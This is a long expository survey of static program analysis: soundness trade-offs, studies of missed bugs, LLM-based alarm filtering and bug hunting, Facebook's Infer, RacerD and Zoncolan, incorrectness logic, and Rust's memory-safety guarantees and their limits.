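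In *Soundness and its Role in Bug Detection Systems*, Xie, Naik and colleagues (2005) treated the choice between sound and unsound tools as a trade-off between missed errors, computing time and the user's time. They expected unsound tools to be widely used first in almost every field, with sound ones following where soundness takes little extra computing or user time, or where a single missed bug could be catastrophic. Astrée fits the second case. They also expected most sound tools to need user annotations, because a little extra information can make an undecidable problem easy.

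### Soundiness

By 2015 most analyzers, like Coverity, missed some bugs by design. Livshits, Sridharan, Smaragdakis and colleagues (2015) wrote in *In Defense of Soundiness* that every realistic whole-program analysis tool they knew of was deliberately unsound. (Astrée is hardly a counterexample, since it handled only part of C.) They proposed the word "soundy" for an analysis that covers all possible behaviour of most language features but deliberately ignores some behaviour of a few features that experts know to be difficult.

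JavaScript's `eval`, which runs text as code, is a typical case. If the text comes from another computer, a sound analyzer would have to assume that `eval` can change almost anything, and would then raise alarms throughout the rest of the program. A soundy analyzer assumes that `eval` does nothing unless it can work out the text in advance. Analyzers for Java usually ignore code written in other languages and reflection, which lets a running program choose a class or method by name. Analyzers for C often ignore some effects of arithmetic on memory addresses and `longjmp`, which jumps out of several functions at once.

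Programmers use these features all the time. Livshits and colleagues point out that very few large JavaScript programs avoid `eval`, so an analysis that is "sound except for `eval`" may guarantee little about real code. They ask researchers to state clearly what each analysis skips and to measure the effect, for example by comparing the analysis's results with how programs behave when run.

The word "soundy" has no fixed meaning. Its definition depends on which language features experts recognise as hard to analyze, so two soundy analyzers for the same language can skip different features. Users have to read each analyzer's list of omissions to know what it guarantees, and once they have read it they don't need the label. The label may also make a tool seem closer to sound than it is.

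Attackers are a more serious problem. Livshits and colleagues count security analyses among the uses that can tolerate unsoundness, which is reasonable for accidental flaws. But suppose an app store checks for malicious apps with a scanner that ignores reflection. An attacker could learn this from the documentation that honest users need, then hide the harmful call behind reflection. Withholding the documentation wouldn't help much, because anyone with a copy of the scanner can test what it misses.

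### What the tools miss

*An Experimental Evaluation of Deliberate Unsoundness in a Static Program Analyzer* (Christakis, Müller and Wüstholz, 2015) reported the kind of measurement the manifesto called for. It studied Clousot, an abstract-interpretation tool for Microsoft's .NET platform. If a method sets `a[0]` to 0 and then `b[0]` to 1, Clousot may conclude that `a[0]` is still 0, even though `a` and `b` could be the same array. It also ignores arithmetic overflow and the code that handles exceptions. The researchers spent two years compiling a list of Clousot's unsound assumptions. They then inserted most of them into the analysed programs as run-time checks and ran the programs' own tests to see which assumptions failed.

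They analysed 978 methods from six open-source projects. Clousot made none of these assumptions in 326 of the methods (33%), many of which were trivial, such as methods that only read or set a field. The tests ran 396 of the remaining 652, and at least one assumption proved false in 55 of those, with the share ranging from 2% to 26% between projects. They examined all 70 violated assumptions by hand, considering every path through each method, and found no error that Clousot had missed because of them. In a password-hashing library, for instance, additions overflowed about 100 million times during the tests, but the programmers had apparently expected this.

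The result is encouraging, but it concerns code that already passed its tests. The checks also left out concurrency and reflection, and 256 methods with unsound assumptions never ran.

Habib and Pradel, in *How Many of All Bugs Do We Find?* (2018), started from known bugs instead. They ran three popular tools (Google's Error Prone, Facebook's Infer and SpotBugs) on 594 bugs that developers had fixed in 15 Java projects. An earlier study had counted a bug as found if a tool gave any warning on a faulty line, and reported detection rates of 50% to 95%. But one of its tools flagged up to 57% of all lines, so many matches were probably coincidences. Habib and Pradel kept a warning only if it was on a line the fix changed or if it disappeared after the fix. This reduced 5,247 warnings to 153, which they compared with the bugs by hand.

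One bug was in a method called `multiply`, which used a fast algorithm even for numbers that the algorithm could not handle. Error Prone flagged the method only for lacking a label that Java programmers conventionally add, so this did not count as finding the bug. Another bug, in code that accepted a time zone and then ignored it, counted as found because a tool warned that the time zone was ignored. Together the three tools found 27 of the 594 bugs, or 4.5%, and only four of the 27 were found by more than one tool. In a larger test on 1,425 Java bugs, *A Comprehensive Study on Quality Assurance Tools for Java* (2023) reports that Error Prone found 7.6%, SpotBugs about 6% and Infer 1.3%. Turning on more warnings does not solve the problem. *How Often Do Single-Statement Bugs Occur?* (2019) reports that SpotBugs with every warning enabled located about 12% of a set of simple one-statement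 bugs, while reporting more than 200 million possible bugs.

Christakis and colleagues found that Clousot's shortcuts hid no errors, while Habib and Pradel found that three similar tools missed 95% of bugs, but the two studies counted different things. The first looked only for errors of the kinds Clousot checks for, such as accesses outside an array. The second counted every bug, whether or not any tool checked for its kind. Of the 20 missed bugs that Habib and Pradel examined, 14 were specific to the application, such as a forgotten special case, and matched no pattern that the tools support. A sound checker for run-time errors would have missed most of these too, because it had no specification of what `multiply` should return. Similarly, in Flow and TypeScript, checking one more property caught more bugs than coming closer to soundness did.

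Security flaws in C programs are a harder test, because many of them are memory errors that analyzers do look for. *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Static C Code Analyzers* (2022) reports that individual tools missed 47% to 80% of real vulnerabilities, and combinations of tools missed 30% to 69%. A narrow specification therefore explains only part of what analyzers miss. The same tools often do much better on artificial test programs, which mostly contain simple errors inserted on purpose.

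Another part is code that the analyzer never reaches. Most whole-program analyzers build a call graph, a map of which methods can call which, and examine only what they can reach from the program's starting points. Android apps make this difficult because the operating system calls many of their methods directly. In 2024, Jordan Samhi and colleagues ran 13 static analysis tools on 1,000 Android apps and compared their call graphs with the methods that ran when the apps were executed. On average, the tools missed 61% of those methods. The more precise call graphs tended to omit more, and add-ons designed to handle reflection and similar features made no significant difference. Clousot avoids this problem because it examines each method separately. Its reassuring result does not carry over to analyzers that depend on a call graph, because one missing link can leave all the code behind it unexamined.

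### Language models as filters and bug hunters

A language model that filters out false alarms might let an analyzer report more possible bugs without driving users away. Du, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs*, tested such filters at the Chinese technology company Tencent, where reviewing one alarm takes 10 to 20 minutes. Of 433 alarms from the company's own analyzer, 328 were false. The best method combined static analysis with a language model and removed 94% to 98% of the false alarms, depending on the model. With Claude Opus 4, released in 2025, the share of alarms that were false fell from 76% to 17%, which would have met Coverity's target. But the filter also discarded 12% of the real bugs, and with another model it discarded 25%.

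*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to use a model without letting it make the final decision. Safely dismissing an alarm requires ruling out every run that could trigger the error, and a plausible explanation from a model doesn't do that. A sound analyzer can rule them out, but it is too slow to examine the whole Linux kernel precisely. The paper's system, Evident, therefore has the model write a small C program that sets up only the code around the alarm. Frama-C/Eva, a sound analyzer that tracks ranges much as in the loop example, then decides whether the error can occur there.

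One example shows why the ranges matter. A driver rejects any input above 16, copies accepted inputs into a 32-bit variable and uses that variable as the limit of a loop over a 16-cell array. But the input is a 64-bit number that may be negative. The number −(2³² − 17) passes the test, becomes 17 when copied, and takes the loop past the end of the array. The code looks safe, and both an earlier model-based filter and human reviewers dismissed the alarm. A model could easily repeat the reviewers' mistake by limiting the input to the range 0 to 16 in the program it writes. Evident prevents this by requiring numeric inputs to cover everything their type allows. It also checks whether the code that the alarm concerns is still reachable.

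Li, Zhou and colleagues compared the approaches on 200 alarms from Android drivers, using GPT-5.5 throughout. BugLens is an existing model-based filter, and Codex is OpenAI's coding agent.

| Method | Who decides | False alarms removed (of 160) | Real bugs removed (of 40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | Model | 124 | 18 |
| Codex, told to avoid discarding bugs | Model | 123 | 11 |
| BugLens | Model | 127 | 14 |
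| Evident | Sound analyzer | 102 | 0 |

With the model choosing the inputs and the checks removed, the system lost 9 of the 40 bugs, even though the sound analyzer still made the decision. The program that the model writes is therefore part of the trusted base. The checks catch common mistakes in it but do not prove that it preserves every error. Losing none of 40 bugs is also consistent with a true loss rate of up to about 7%, even if the bugs are treated as independent, and 39 of them came from a single detector.

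Other researchers use models to look for bugs that analyzers miss. *KNighter* (2025) uses a model to write checkers based on past bug fixes in the Linux kernel. The checkers look for similar mistakes and run like any other static analysis. They found 92 previously unknown vulnerabilities, which had been in the kernel for 4.3 years on average and differed from those that expert-written analyzers find. This helps with the problem Habib and Pradel identified, that tools look for too few kinds of bug, although each checker still covers only one pattern.

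Coding agents can also read a project directly. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared two such agents, five specialised model-based tools and four traditional analyzers on 265 known vulnerabilities. The agents found the most, though some of the published fixes may have been in the models' training data. False alarms remained a problem for both traditional and model-based tools. Of 6,442 warnings sampled from 24 active projects, 5,896 were false. The model-based tools were also expensive, at up to $1,248 for a single project.

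Running the code can filter out many of these false alarms, since a crash shows a real fault. In *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough*, Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues (2026) had agents propose vulnerabilities and test them. With help from Claude Opus 4.6, a general-purpose model, the researchers found around 200 distinct crashes in the Linux kernel, and more than 20 of the bugs already have entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Commercial and academic static analyzers had already examined this code, and Google had tested it continuously with random inputs since 2016.

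## Infer at Facebook, from proof tool to code-review comments (2009–2026)

Infer was one of the three tools that together missed 95% of Habib and Pradel's bugs, but its designers had started out trying to prove that large programs never misuse memory. Astrée could do this only for programs that never request more memory while running. Most programs do so constantly, to build lists, trees and other structures from cells that hold each other's addresses. According to *Separation Logic* (O'Hearn, 2019), accurate analyses of such structures had reached programs of about 10,000 lines by 2008. The main obstacle to analyzing larger programs was that somebody had to write preconditions for each one, describing what must be true of memory when a procedure starts. This could mean studying the code for weeks before running the tool.

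### How Infer guesses what a procedure needs

These two C procedures have no written preconditions:

```c
void clear(int *p) {
    *p = 0;
}

int *start(int *x) {
    int *y = malloc(sizeof(int));
    clear(x);
    clear(y);
    return y;
}
```

An `int *` is the address of a memory cell that holds a whole number. `clear` writes 0 into the cell at address `p`. `start` requests a new cell from `malloc`, clears both that cell and the one its caller supplied, and returns the new cell's address. `clear` is safe only if `p` is the address of a cell that the program may use, and Infer has to work out this condition itself.

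Infer describes memory in separation logic, which O'Hearn, John Reynolds and others developed around 2000. The formula `x ↦ 5` describes a single cell at address `x` that contains 5. The formula `x ↦ 5 * y ↦ 5` describes two such cells in separate parts of memory. The star means "and separately". With an ordinary "and", `x` and `y` could be two names for one cell, so writing 0 through `x` might also change the value at `y`. After every write, an analyzer would have to recheck every fact it had recorded about other cells. The star rules this out, so a write through `x` affects only the part of the formula about `x`.

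The frame rule extends this idea to whole procedures. If a procedure turns memory described by `P` into memory described by `Q`, it also turns `P * F` into `Q * F`, where `F` (the frame) describes separate memory that the procedure does not touch. A procedure's description therefore only has to mention the memory that the procedure uses.

The analysis begins with procedures that call no others. For `clear`, Infer starts by assuming nothing about memory. The line `*p = 0` needs a cell at `p`, so Infer adds `p ↦ _` to the precondition, where the underscore stands for any value, and continues as if the cell had been there from the start. It then stores a summary that `clear(p)` needs `p ↦ _` and leaves `p ↦ 0`.

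Next comes `start`. If `malloc` succeeds, memory contains `y ↦ _`. The call `clear(x)` needs `x ↦ _`, according to the stored summary, so Infer has to fill two gaps at once:

```
y ↦ _  *  (missing)   implies   x ↦ _  *  (left over)
```

Infer adds the missing part, `x ↦ _`, to the precondition of `start`. By the frame rule, the call does not change the part left over, `y ↦ _`, so memory is now `x ↦ 0 * y ↦ _`. For the call `clear(y)`, Infer reuses the same summary with `y` in place of `p`. This time nothing is missing and `x ↦ 0` is left over. The summary of `start` is that it needs `x ↦ _` and leaves `x ↦ 0 * result ↦ 0`.

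Philosophers use the term "abduction" for inferring a missing assumption. Infer's designers call their version "bi-abduction" because it finds the missing part and the leftover part together.

`malloc` can also fail and return null, an address with no usable cell. The call `clear(y)` then needs a cell at null, which no caller of `start` can supply. Infer's *Separation logic and bi-abduction* explains that the tool reports a potential bug when its reasoning fails in this way.

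The analysis has to make bolder guesses about loops. If a loop frees a linked list one cell at a time, the analysis finds that the loop needs one cell, then two linked cells, then three. After a few steps it guesses that the loop needs a list of any length. This guess can be wrong, since a loop that always moves two cells forward is safe only on lists of even length. *Compositional Shape Analysis by means of Bi-Abduction* (Calcagno, Distefano and colleagues, 2011) therefore adds a second pass that makes no guesses and discards any precondition under which an error could still occur. The prototype found safe preconditions for 12 of 13 small list programs. For the remaining program, which merges two sorted lists, the second pass discarded all 30 candidate preconditions.

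Such a failure affects only the procedure where it occurs and those that depend on it, so the prototype could prove properties of some procedures in a codebase of more than three million lines even though it proved nothing about others.

Summaries also let Infer analyze a change quickly. If a developer edits `start`, the stored summary of `clear` remains valid, and Infer needs new summaries only for `start` and the procedures that depend on it, so the size of the rest of the program hardly affects the analysis time. *Moving Fast with Software Verification* (Calcagno, Distefano and colleagues, 2015) describes how Facebook used this. A full nightly analysis of its Android and iPhone apps could take more than four hours, but Infer stored the resulting summaries. By reusing them, Facebook aimed to have Infer comment on each code change within ten minutes on average.

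Three of the researchers, Cristiano Calcagno, Dino Distefano and O'Hearn, had founded the company Monoidics in 2009 to sell Infer. Facebook bought the company in 2013 and released Infer as open-source software in 2015. By then, Infer's proofs already guaranteed less in practice than in theory. According to the 2015 article, Infer's summaries are guaranteed to be true only in a mathematical model of programs. The model leaves out concurrency and dynamic dispatch, in which a running program selects among several versions of a method, and Facebook's apps relied on both.

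### The same analysis, overnight and during code review

At first, Facebook ran Infer once a night on its entire Android codebase. The Infer team reviewed the results and assigned 20 to 30 issues to the developers who seemed best placed to fix them. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (2019) reports that the developers acted on almost none, although the team believed that fewer than 20% of the reports were false alarms. The team then switched to running Infer on each code change and posting its reports as comments during code review. The fix rate (the share of reported issues that developers resolve) rose to over 70%, although the analysis and the rate of false alarms had not changed.

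Facebook's developers were not surprised. A report about old code interrupts their current work, and they have to remember or learn how that code works. The report may also reach the wrong person, since the code's author may have left the company. During review, the author of a change is already thinking about it and expects comments.

These explanations are plausible, but Facebook did not run a controlled trial, so the comparison cannot show how much of the improvement came from timing. The nightly reports concerned code that was already in the app, and a bug that has been there for months without visible trouble may deserve less attention than a new one. Changing old code also carries risk. A review comment is seen by a colleague who has to approve the change, which creates some pressure to respond. The team had also chosen the nightly issues and their recipients by hand. Still, the difference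 is much too large to be chance, even with so few nightly issues, and it shows that a low rate of false alarms is not enough to make people use a tool.

During code review, Infer by default comments only on issues that a change introduces, so older errors remain until somebody looks for them. Infer therefore helps developers avoid making the code worse, which is a weaker promise than ensuring that the code is free of these errors.

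The developers' explanations also depend on the limits of human attention, so a nightly list might work better with AI coding agents than it did with Facebook's developers. An agent can start on an old report without abandoning other work, although someone still has to review its fix.

Facebook's developers had resolved over 100,000 of Infer's reports by 2019, most of them raised during review. Besides making Infer fast, summaries let it find bugs that spanned several procedures. Such bugs accounted for over half of the fixes for null errors, data races and security issues in 2017. In one bug in the encryption library OpenSSL, a null value came from several calls down, and Infer's explanation of how it caused the error had 61 steps. An analysis that examined each procedure in isolation would have missed that bug.

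### RacerD: from no races to real races

In early 2016, a team at Facebook began work on a tool to prove programs free of data races. A data race occurs when two threads (parts of a program that run at the same time) can access the same memory at once and at least one of them writes to it. This Java class has one:

```java
@ThreadSafe
class Counter {
    private int count;
    synchronized void add() { count = count + 1; }
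    int get() { return count; }
}
```

The keyword `synchronized` makes a thread acquire a lock before it runs `add`, so two threads can't run `add` at the same time. But `get` does not acquire the lock, so it can read `count` while another thread is changing it and return an outdated value.

The team expected a proof of concept to take about two years, but after ten months, engineers on Facebook's Android app asked for help. They wanted to lay out the News Feed using several threads, but hundreds of existing classes had been written for only one. They needed a tool soon, and they could not annotate all this code to show which lock protected which data. *RacerD* (Blackshear, Gorogiannis and colleagues, 2018) describes how the team gave up on proving that no data races could occur and set out to find many real ones quickly.

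The resulting tool, RacerD, runs as part of Infer. It doesn't try out the different orders in which threads might run, because there are far too many. For two threads of 40 instructions each, a tool that checked a billion orders per second would need over three million years. RacerD instead summarises each method separately. For `add`, it records a write to `this.count` with a lock held, and for `get`, a read of `this.count` without one. It then compares the summaries and reports a race if all of these conditions hold:

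- Both methods access memory through the same expression, such as `this.count`.
- At least one of them writes.
- At least one holds no lock.
- The accesses can happen on different threads.
- Neither access is to an object that RacerD considers private to one thread.

Each condition keeps the analysis simple or avoids false alarms, but several also make it miss errors. RacerD checks whether a method holds a lock but not which one, so it misses races between methods that hold different locks. It also misses races where two different expressions refer to the same memory, or where an object that started out private has since been passed to another thread. Members of the team tried to detect the last two kinds of race, but their additions raised too many false alarms to be deployed.

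Gorogiannis, O'Hearn and Sergey (2018), in *A True Positives Theorem for a Static Race Detector Extended Version*, asked whether a tool with such gaps could still have a guarantee. They proved that, under certain assumptions, every race reported by an idealized version called RacerDX can happen in some run of a simplified program. The simplified program has no recursion, and every `if` and every loop in it makes its choice at random.

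Suppose one method writes to a field only when a fixed setting is on, and another reads the field only when the setting is off. The two accesses can never happen in the same run of the real program. But the simplified language chooses branches at random, so both methods may access the field, and a reported race counts as real. Gorogiannis and colleagues defend this assumption by pointing out that most of Facebook's product code does not use conditions to control access between threads. They exclude recursion because a method that calls itself forever might prevent the program from reaching a reported race.

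This theorem is the reverse of a soundness guarantee. RacerDX may miss any number of races, but it raises no false alarms in the simplified language. The theorem does not hold for RacerD, the deployed tool. In tests on real Java projects, RacerDX made 10% to 57% fewer reports than RacerD, and nobody had determined how many of RacerD's extra reports were real races. Still, RacerD's developers began to use the theorem as a guide, and made RacerD treat everything inside a private object as private too. This assumption can hide races, but it avoids false alarms and usually holds in practice.

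Developers made over 2,500 fixes in response to RacerD in the year to March 2018. Hundreds of these only added annotations to document which threads the code would run on, without removing a race. The News Feed conversion succeeded and made scrolling more than 5% faster. One of the engineers who worked on it said the conversion would not have been tenable without Infer.

The fix rate was about 50%, but some of the unfixed reports may have been real, since a developer may fix a race in a later change or the fault may lie in another team's code. To allow for this, Blackshear and colleagues looked at another of their analyses, which in theory raises no false alarms, and found that developers immediately fixed only 70% of its reports. They subtracted the other 30 percentage points from RacerD's 50% of unfixed reports and guessed that about 20% of its reports were false. But if developers immediately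 fix 70% of real races and ignore every false alarm, a fix rate of 50% means that 71% of reports are real and 29% are false. If they immediately fix only 60% of real races, because races are harder to deal with, the share of false reports falls to 17%. The guess is reasonable, but it depends heavily on the untested assumption that developers fix real races as readily as the problems found by the other analysis.

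Over the same year, the team learned of only three races that RacerD had missed in production, all because of programming errors in the tool that they later corrected, not the gaps they had accepted in its design. This surprised them, and they warned that other races might have occurred unnoticed. Some probably did, since a race may cause trouble only when two threads happen to run in an unlucky order, and such failures are hard to reproduce.

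Chord, an older race detector, aims to prove the absence of races, apart from some Java features that it ignores. On eight Java programs, it raised at least three times as many alarms as RacerD. Blackshear and colleagues checked all the alarms for one of these programs, a web downloader, by hand. Chord raised 30 alarms, of which 6 were real. RacerD raised 9, all real, including Chord's 6 and 3 that Chord missed. This suggests that a tool designed to find every race doesn't necessarily find more of them in practice, though the evidence comes from one small program and the people who checked the alarms had built RacerD.

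### A logic for proving that bugs exist

RacerD's theorem applies to one tool and one kind of error. In 2020, O'Hearn published a more general theory, incorrectness logic, for proving that programs contain bugs. Edsko de Vries and Vasileios Koutavas had described a closely related logic in 2011.

Traditional program proofs use statements of the form `{P} code {Q}`, meaning that every run that starts in a state described by P and finishes ends in a state described by Q. In incorrectness logic, `[P] code [Q]` means that every state described by Q is the result of some run that starts in P. If Q describes a crash, the statement proves that the crash can happen. Take this procedure:

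```c
void store(int *p, int n) {
    if (n == 7) p = NULL;
    *p = n;
}
```

A proof that `store` is safe would have to cover every value of `n` and would fail at 7, but we can prove that it is faulty by following just one path. If `n` is 7, `p` becomes null and the next line crashes. We can write this as `[n == 7] store(p, n) [crash]`, which is true even if we know nothing about the other values.

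Incorrectness logic suits tools that have to be fast. Ignoring a path in a traditional proof may hide an error and so make the conclusion false. In incorrectness logic, it means that fewer bugs are proved, but those that are proved are still real. An analyzer can therefore follow a loop for only a few rounds, or give up on a complicated branch, without making its reports less reliable. In 1996, Jackson and Wing argued for giving up the ability to find proofs in order to detect errors reliably, and incorrectness logic gives a precise account of what such a tool can still prove.

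Infer's newer memory analysis, Pulse, combines these ideas with separation logic and summaries. Perhaps no caller ever passes 7 to `store`, so Pulse records the crash in the summary as a latent issue without reporting it yet. If another procedure calls `store(&x, 7)`, the crash no longer depends on any input, and Pulse reports it. Developers get fewer reports that they would dismiss as unrealistic, but Pulse also doesn't report crashes that depend on input from outside the program, which an attacker might be able to control.

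In 2022, Quang Loc Le, Azalea Raad and colleagues reported that a version of Pulse called Pulse-X had found 15 new bugs in OpenSSL, which its maintainers then fixed. In 2024, Raad, Julien Vanegue and O'Hearn extended Pulse to detect loops that never end and found several in widely used libraries. Even with this logic, Pulse can raise false alarms, because it has to make assumptions about functions whose code it can't see, and those assumptions can be wrong.

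According to Infer's documentation, Pulse is gradually replacing the original bi-abduction analysis. Pulse still uses summaries and searches for missing preconditions, but the memory analysis now aims to prove that procedures can fail rather than that they are safe.

### Zoncolan and the errors that nobody observes

Most of the code for Facebook's website, over 100 million lines, was in Hack, the company's typed variant of PHP, and mistakes there could expose every user's data. Facebook built another analyzer, Zoncolan, to find security and privacy flaws in this code. Like Infer, Zoncolan summarizes each method, and it can analyze the whole codebase in under 30 minutes on one 24-core server.

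Zoncolan follows untrusted data from where it enters the program to sensitive operations. In one example from *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook*, a web page inserted a `member_id` from the user's request into the address where a form would be sent. An attacker could set `member_id` to `../../users/delete_user/`. Each `../` moves up one level in the address, so anyone who submitted the form would delete their own account instead of adding a member to a group. Zoncolan detects that the attacker's text can reach the form's address, even if it passes through many methods first.

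Unlike Coverity's vendor, Facebook could avoid part of the trade-off between missed errors and false alarms by sending different reports to different people:

| Confidence in the report | Who receives it | When |
|---|---|---|
| High | The developer, as an automatic comment | During code review |
| Medium | The security engineer on call | During code review |
| Low | Security engineers who search the full list | After the change is in the codebase |

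A security engineer looking for flaws can tolerate many more false alarms than a developer trying to finish a feature, so Facebook could keep the uncertain reports without annoying most of its staff. Zoncolan checked for only about a third of its categories of flaw during code review, but in one six-month period those checks caught 211 severe flaws, compared with 122 caught in existing code. Reading the uncertain reports takes more security experts than many organisations have.

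Zoncolan detected 43.3% of the severe security bugs that Facebook knew about, more than either manual security reviews or the company's bug bounty program. People acted on about 80% of Zoncolan's reports, and Facebook knew of about 11 bugs it had missed. Facebook typically evaluates its analyzers this way, by how often people act on their reports and how many missed bugs come to light by other means. It makes no claims about the true rates of false alarms and missed errors.

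A fix rate is more practical to measure than missed errors or false alarms. To measure missed errors, the company would need to know about bugs that nobody has found. False alarms are easier to count in principle, but someone would have to judge every report while the code kept changing. For data races, Blackshear and colleagues found that even several hours of study often did not settle whether a report was real. A fix rate is available every day and reflects whether people find the tool useful.

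But people can act on a report without removing a danger. They may change harmless code because that is easier than disputing the report, or add an annotation that silences the tool. They may ignore a real flaw they don't understand, as Coverity's customers sometimes did. A company that selects its checks by their fix rate will tend to favour errors that are easy to explain and repair.

The count of 11 misses is even easier to misread, because Facebook counts a bug as a miss only if Zoncolan already had a category for it. More than half of the known severe bugs were found by other means, and most of those not counted as misses were presumably flaws that Zoncolan was never designed to find. Its categories come largely from past bugs that Facebook's security engineers considered suitable for static analysis, so a new kind of flaw counts as a miss only after somebody has discovered it and written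 a rule.

The count also depends on who finds the flaw. If an app crashes on a user's phone, Facebook receives a record, so a missed null error is likely to show up eventually. A security flaw may cause no crash. Outsiders who want a reward will report it, but an attacker will keep it secret for as long as possible.

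## Rust and memory safety with marked exceptions (2010–2026)

The flaws that attackers keep secret are often memory errors. *Safe Systems Programming in Rust* (Jung, Jourdan and colleagues, 2021) cites Microsoft's estimate that 70% of the security vulnerabilities it fixes violate memory safety. Infer looks for such errors in finished code, while Rust is meant to prevent them. Mozilla announced Rust in 2010, and the first stable version came out in 2015. Its compiler rejects any program that it cannot show to be memory safe.

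Java has been memory safe since the 1990s, but it relies on a garbage collector, which looks for unused memory while the program runs. Developers of operating systems and browsers often can't accept the delays or the loss of control over memory, so they stayed with C and C++. Rust has no garbage collector. Its compiler works out in advance when the program can safely release each piece of memory. Where that is too difficult, programmers can bypass some of the checks, but they have to mark that code with `unsafe`.

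### Owners, borrowers and lifetimes

This C program uses a memory cell after giving it back:

```c
int *cell = malloc(sizeof(int));
*cell = 7;
int *view = cell;
free(cell);
printf("%d\n", *view);
```

After `free`, another part of the program may receive the same cell and store something else in it, which the last line would then print. If the last line wrote to the cell instead, it would overwrite the other part's data. Programmers call this error a use-after-free. C compilers accept the program, at most with a warning. The Rust compiler rejects the equivalent:

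```rust
let cell = Box::new(7);
let view = &cell;
drop(cell);
println!("{}", view);
```

`Box::new(7)` reserves a memory cell, stores 7 in it and makes the variable `cell` its owner. A piece of memory in Rust has one owner at a time. When the owner goes out of scope, usually at the end of a function, the program releases the memory automatically. The program can also transfer ownership. Here `drop(cell)` transfers it to a function that releases the memory at once, and the program may not use `cell` afterwards.

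The `&` in the second line creates a reference, which borrows the value without owning it. Every borrow has a lifetime, and this one runs from the second line to the fourth, where the program last uses `view`. The owner may not release the value or pass it on during that lifetime. The third line breaks this rule, so the compiler reports an error. If the last two lines were swapped, the program would compile. The compiler makes these checks before the program runs, so they don't slow it down.

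If a function returns a reference, the function's type states which inputs the reference borrows from. The compiler can therefore check each function separately, much as Infer does with its summaries, but Rust programmers, unlike Infer's users, have to write some of this information themselves.

Memory can also become invalid when a program changes a value. Jung and colleagues describe a growable list in C++ that contains 10 and 11, with a pointer to the 11. If the program appends 12 when the list has no spare room, the library moves the list to a larger block of memory and releases the old one, which the pointer still points to. The error is easy to miss because it occurs only when the list is full, and the code that appends the number may be several function calls away. Rust prevents it with a second rule. At any time, a value can have any number of shared references, which normally allow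 only reading, or a single mutable reference, which also allows writing, but not both.

The same rule prevents data races. RacerD's developers had given up on proving that code had none, partly because Facebook's Java code did not specify which lock protected which data. In Rust, the types contain this information. If several threads need to change a list, the programmer can put it inside a `Mutex`, which gives a thread access to the list only while it holds the lock.

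### A correct program that Rust rejects

```rust
let mut v = vec![10, 11];
let a = &mut v[0];
let b = &mut v[1];
*a += 1;
*b += 1;
```

This program is harmless, because `a` and `b` refer to different cells. But the compiler treats each reference as a mutable borrow of the whole list, and it doesn't allow two of those at once. Doubly linked lists are a more serious case. The neighbours on either side of each item point to it, so no item can have the single mutable reference needed to change it.

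An `unsafe` block lets the programmer take over part of the compiler's job. Inside it, a program can follow raw pointers (addresses whose validity the compiler doesn't track, as in C), call functions that are themselves marked `unsafe`, including most functions written in C, and use a few other features, such as global variables that any thread can change. The remaining checks stay on. The compiler would still reject the program above if someone simply wrapped it in an `unsafe` block, because `a` and `b` are ordinary references. A programmer has to use raw pointers explicitly:

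```rust
fn first_two(v: &mut [i32]) -> (&mut i32, &mut i32) {
    assert!(v.len() >= 2);
    let p = v.as_mut_ptr();
    // SAFETY: both cells exist, and they do not overlap.
    unsafe { (&mut *p, &mut *p.add(1)) }
}
```

The function takes the address of the first cell and creates one reference to that cell and one to the next. Callers don't need to write `unsafe` or know that the function does. The types prevent them from using the list in any other way until they have finished with both references, and the `assert!` line stops the program if the list is too short. No caller can cause a memory error through this function, so programmers call its interface safe. Rust's standard library uses the same technique for growable lists, locks and shared data.

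Without the `assert!` line, the compiler would still accept the function, but a caller with a one-item list would receive a reference to memory past the end of the list. That line is outside the `unsafe` block, so the trusted base includes the ordinary code that an `unsafe` block depends on, and counting only the lines inside such blocks underestimates its size.

The marking still helps reviewers, who can find every `unsafe` block with a text search. The line `#![forbid(unsafe_code)]` makes the compiler reject any such block in a package, but not in the libraries the package uses.

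### What RustBelt proved, and on what condition

The usual proof of type soundness covers only programs that the type checker accepts in full, and the checker cannot verify that raw pointers are used safely. Almost every real Rust program depends on a library that uses them. *RustBelt* (Jung, Jourdan and colleagues, 2018) therefore defined safety by what code does rather than by which rules it follows. Each library interface has a contract. For `first_two`, the contract would require the function to return two valid references that don't overlap whenever it is given a valid list.

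RustBelt proves once, for all code without `unsafe`, that anything the type checker accepts fulfils its contract. A library with `unsafe` blocks needs its own proof that it fulfils its contract. A person writes this proof by hand in a version of separation logic, the logic behind Infer, and a computer checks it. Together these proofs establish that a Rust program is memory safe and free of data races if its only `unsafe` blocks are in libraries that someone has proved to fulfil their contracts.

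The researchers proved this for several important libraries, including `Arc`, which lets threads share data and releases it when the last one has finished. The work also exposed a mistake in the standard library that allowed data races through `Mutex`. But most public packages with `unsafe` blocks have no such proof. Jung and colleagues wrote in 2021 that proving a library correct required a deep background in formal semantics. For most programs, then, the evidence that the theorem's condition holds comes from code review and testing.

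The theorem also concerns a mathematical model of a large part of Rust. The model left out traits, which describe the operations a type supports, and the real compiler has had bugs in handling them. Jung and colleagues cite issue 57893 on Rust's bug tracker, reported in 2019, which lets a program treat a value of any type as any other type without using `unsafe`. Issue 25860, reported in 2015, lets a program extend the lifetime of a reference indefinitely. It was still open in 2024, when programmers published cve-rs, a joke library that uses it to produce a use-after-free without `unsafe`.

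Programmers are unlikely to write such code by accident, so these bugs hardly affect ordinary development. They would matter to anyone who let strangers submit Rust code and relied on the compiler to make it harmless.

### Leaks, crashes and Cloudflare's outage

A memory-safe Rust program can still leak memory. Two pieces of data that refer to each other can keep each other in memory forever, and the standard library has a safe function, `mem::forget`, that discards a value without cleaning up after it. Threads can also wait forever for each other's locks. The compiler doesn't check whether a program computes what it is supposed to, and it accepts programs that crash. If a program tries to read an eleventh item from a ten-item list with `v[10]`, a run-time check causes a panic, which normally stops at least the current thread.

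A panic caused an outage at the internet company Cloudflare on 18 November 2025 (Cloudflare, 2025). The company's servers use a machine-learning model to estimate whether a visitor is a bot, and they receive a new list of the model's inputs every few minutes. That morning, engineers changed the permissions of a database. The query that produced the list did not specify a database, so it began to return duplicate entries. The list grew from about 60 entries to more than the 200 for which the servers had reserved memory.

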